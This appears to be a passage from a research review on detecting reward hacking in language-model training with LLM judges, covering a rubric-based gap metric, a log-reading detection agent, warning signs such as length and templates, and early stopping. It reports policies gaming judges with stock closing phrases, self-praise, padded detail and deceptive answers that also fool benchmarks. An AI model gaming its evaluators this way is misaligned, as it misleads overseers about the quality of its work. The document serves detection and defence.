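The measure makes sense only if the answers written with the rubric stay good throughout training. They did in the runs with the weak judge, where the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 on medical prompts, at least 0.45 above the policy's ordinary answers, and between 0.65 and 0.69 on science prompts, at least 0.32 above. As a policy learns to collect false credit, its ordinary answers presumably become less like these. For example, it may write "tests may be needed" by default but still name the scan when given a rubric that requires it.

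In all four main runs, the self-internalization gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlations, because any two curves that rise early in training and then level off will correlate strongly. The gap stopped closing partway through training with the weak judge, while it kept closing to the end with the strong judge.

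Longer answers don't seem to explain this pattern. Answer length increased more in the weak-judge runs, so if length alone closed the gap, the gap should have closed most in those runs.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge and two larger policies. The gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score, which was highest at the final checkpoint. That run therefore can't show whether the gap detects a decline, but it does show that the gap can suggest stopping slightly too soon. Across the three sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45–1.81% when choosing by the training judge's score.

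The gap measures how close the policy is to answers written for the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, yet judges without a rubric preferred the starting model's answers. The evidence is also limited to six runs, one per configuration, all with Qwen2.5 policies.

### An agent that reads the training log

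A training log usually contains the prompts, answers and scores from every step, and comparing early answers with late ones can reveal a habit that looks harmless in any single answer. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent for this, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy exploited a planted bias. The agent receives the step number, prompt, answer, rubric and overall training score, but not the clean score or the bonus, so it has to infer the exploit from the answers.

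In one HealthBench run, the bias favoured closing phrases such as "feel free to ask". The agent sampled answers from across the run, found the phrase and measured how often it appeared at different steps. It then examined the steps around the rise more closely and put the onset at step 91, which matched the reference. A development version of the agent, based on another model, compared only the first and last steps of a different run. It identified the exploit but put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

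The table compares RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent given the same files, and with two fixed monitors. The monitors read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. The error is the total distance from the reference onsets, in training steps, over the runs where the method raised an alert. The last column counts only the distance outside the range of plausible onsets.

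| Detector | Runs missed | Total error | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 | 11 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 198 | 80 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 0 | 269 | 86 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 0 | 274 | 224 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 0 | 420 | 329 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 | 217 | 172 |
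| Fixed monitor that also sees the score | 3 | 300 | 255 |

The best version of RHDA misjudged the onset of exploitation by an average of 20 steps per run. Most of its error came from the fixed-layout run, where exploitation spread so slowly that any onset between steps 301 and 443 was defensible. The same Qwen model did worse inside Claude Code, so RHDA's search procedure also contributed to its accuracy. RHDA cost about five cents per run, compared with about \$1.50 for Claude Code with Sonnet or Opus.

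RHDA was better at detecting when the exploit began than at identifying what it was. With Qwen3.5-397B, it timed the exploit in the HealthBench self-praise run to within one step but misidentified it as a formatting template. A developer who responded by penalising templates could have failed to reduce the self-praise.

These results probably overstate how well the agent would do during a live run. It worked on complete logs, so it could compare early answers with those from the end of training, when the exploit was obvious. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. Each run also had a single planted bias worth half the reward scale, and the weaker, overlapping biases of an ordinary judge would be harder to detect.

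### Length, templates and falling diversity

Some warning signs take almost no effort to record, and the easiest is answer length. It grew in all of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs. With the weak judge, medical answers became 4.1 times as long and science answers 2.4 times as long. With the strong judge, they became 2.8 and 1.6 times as long. A developer who saw answers grow to 2.5 times their original length could not tell from length alone whether the run resembled the weak judge's science run or the strong judge's medical run.

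Length can also stay steady while exploitation continues. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words after early experiments produced much longer ones. Later in training, the plans still gained unnecessary details, which may have misled the training judge.

Repeated templates are a more specific sign of exploitation, but ordinary formatting can cause false alarms. In the fixed-layout run, Claude Code with Opus attributed the exploitation to Markdown formatting and placed its onset 180 steps too early. In a self-praise run, Claude Code with Haiku attributed it to growing length and placed the onset 302 steps too early.

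A policy that relies on templates also becomes more predictable. Yang and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when the policy's next token is harder to predict. Single readings were noisy, so they averaged entropy over steps 300 to 600 of the science runs and got 0.295 without dropout and 0.347 with it. The policy trained with dropout still lost more than 16 points of reference score after its peak, so higher entropy doesn't mean a run is healthy. Low entropy doesn't prove exploitation either, since a policy that has learned the right answer also becomes more predictable.

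These signs are most useful for deciding when to read the answers. Five members of Wang's team labelled how strongly 120 answers showed a planted feature, without knowing which training step each answer came from. All five agreed on 71% of the answers, and at least three agreed on each of the others. People can therefore recognise an exploit consistently once they know what to look for. The labellers had definitions of the features, so the test doesn't show whether they would have noticed an unfamiliar one.

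### Why a steady benchmark score proves little

Many public benchmarks also use a language model as the judge, so an exploit that works on the training judge may work on them too. One policy that Wang and colleagues trained on HealthBench learned to write warm closings. It scored 4.2 points lower on HealthBench than the policy trained without a planted bias, but about the same on Arena-Hard (10.7 versus 10.6). One of Liu and colleagues' policies used deceptive answers to come close to OpenAI's o3 on both parts of Arena-Hard, even after the benchmark's correction for style.

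A benchmark from the same field with its own detailed criteria can be more informative. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, HealthBench scores peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score and then fell. But HealthBench scores rose in the run with the strong judge, even though the answers had become worse according to judges without a rubric.

### Stopping early

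A developer can't recognise a peak until the score has begun to fall, so it is practical to save checkpoints, continue training for several more evaluations and then return to the best checkpoint. Small differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise, and picking the highest of 20 scores favours a lucky one, so the final evaluation should use different prompts from those used to choose the checkpoint.

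Early stopping preserves much more quality in some runs than in others. In Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, returning to the best checkpoint would have avoided a 21.5-point drop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the weak judge, it would have saved less than 2% of panel reward, because the panel's score mostly levelled off. Early stopping can still save compute in such a run. The 7-billion-parameter policy reached its best panel score at step 250 of 475, so almost half of the training did not improve that score further.

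Stopping training doesn't remove the false credit that the policy has learned to collect. In the science run with the weak judge, 63% of the new credit was already false at the first checkpoint. Stopping also doesn't replace a better judge, since even the best checkpoint from the medical run with the weak judge scored lower on HealthBench than the strong judge's final policy.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule that stops training before the true reward can decline, using simulated environments where that reward is known. The rule prevented a decline in every case but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. A developer with a trustworthy reference judge can instead wait for an actual decline and go back to an earlier checkpoint.
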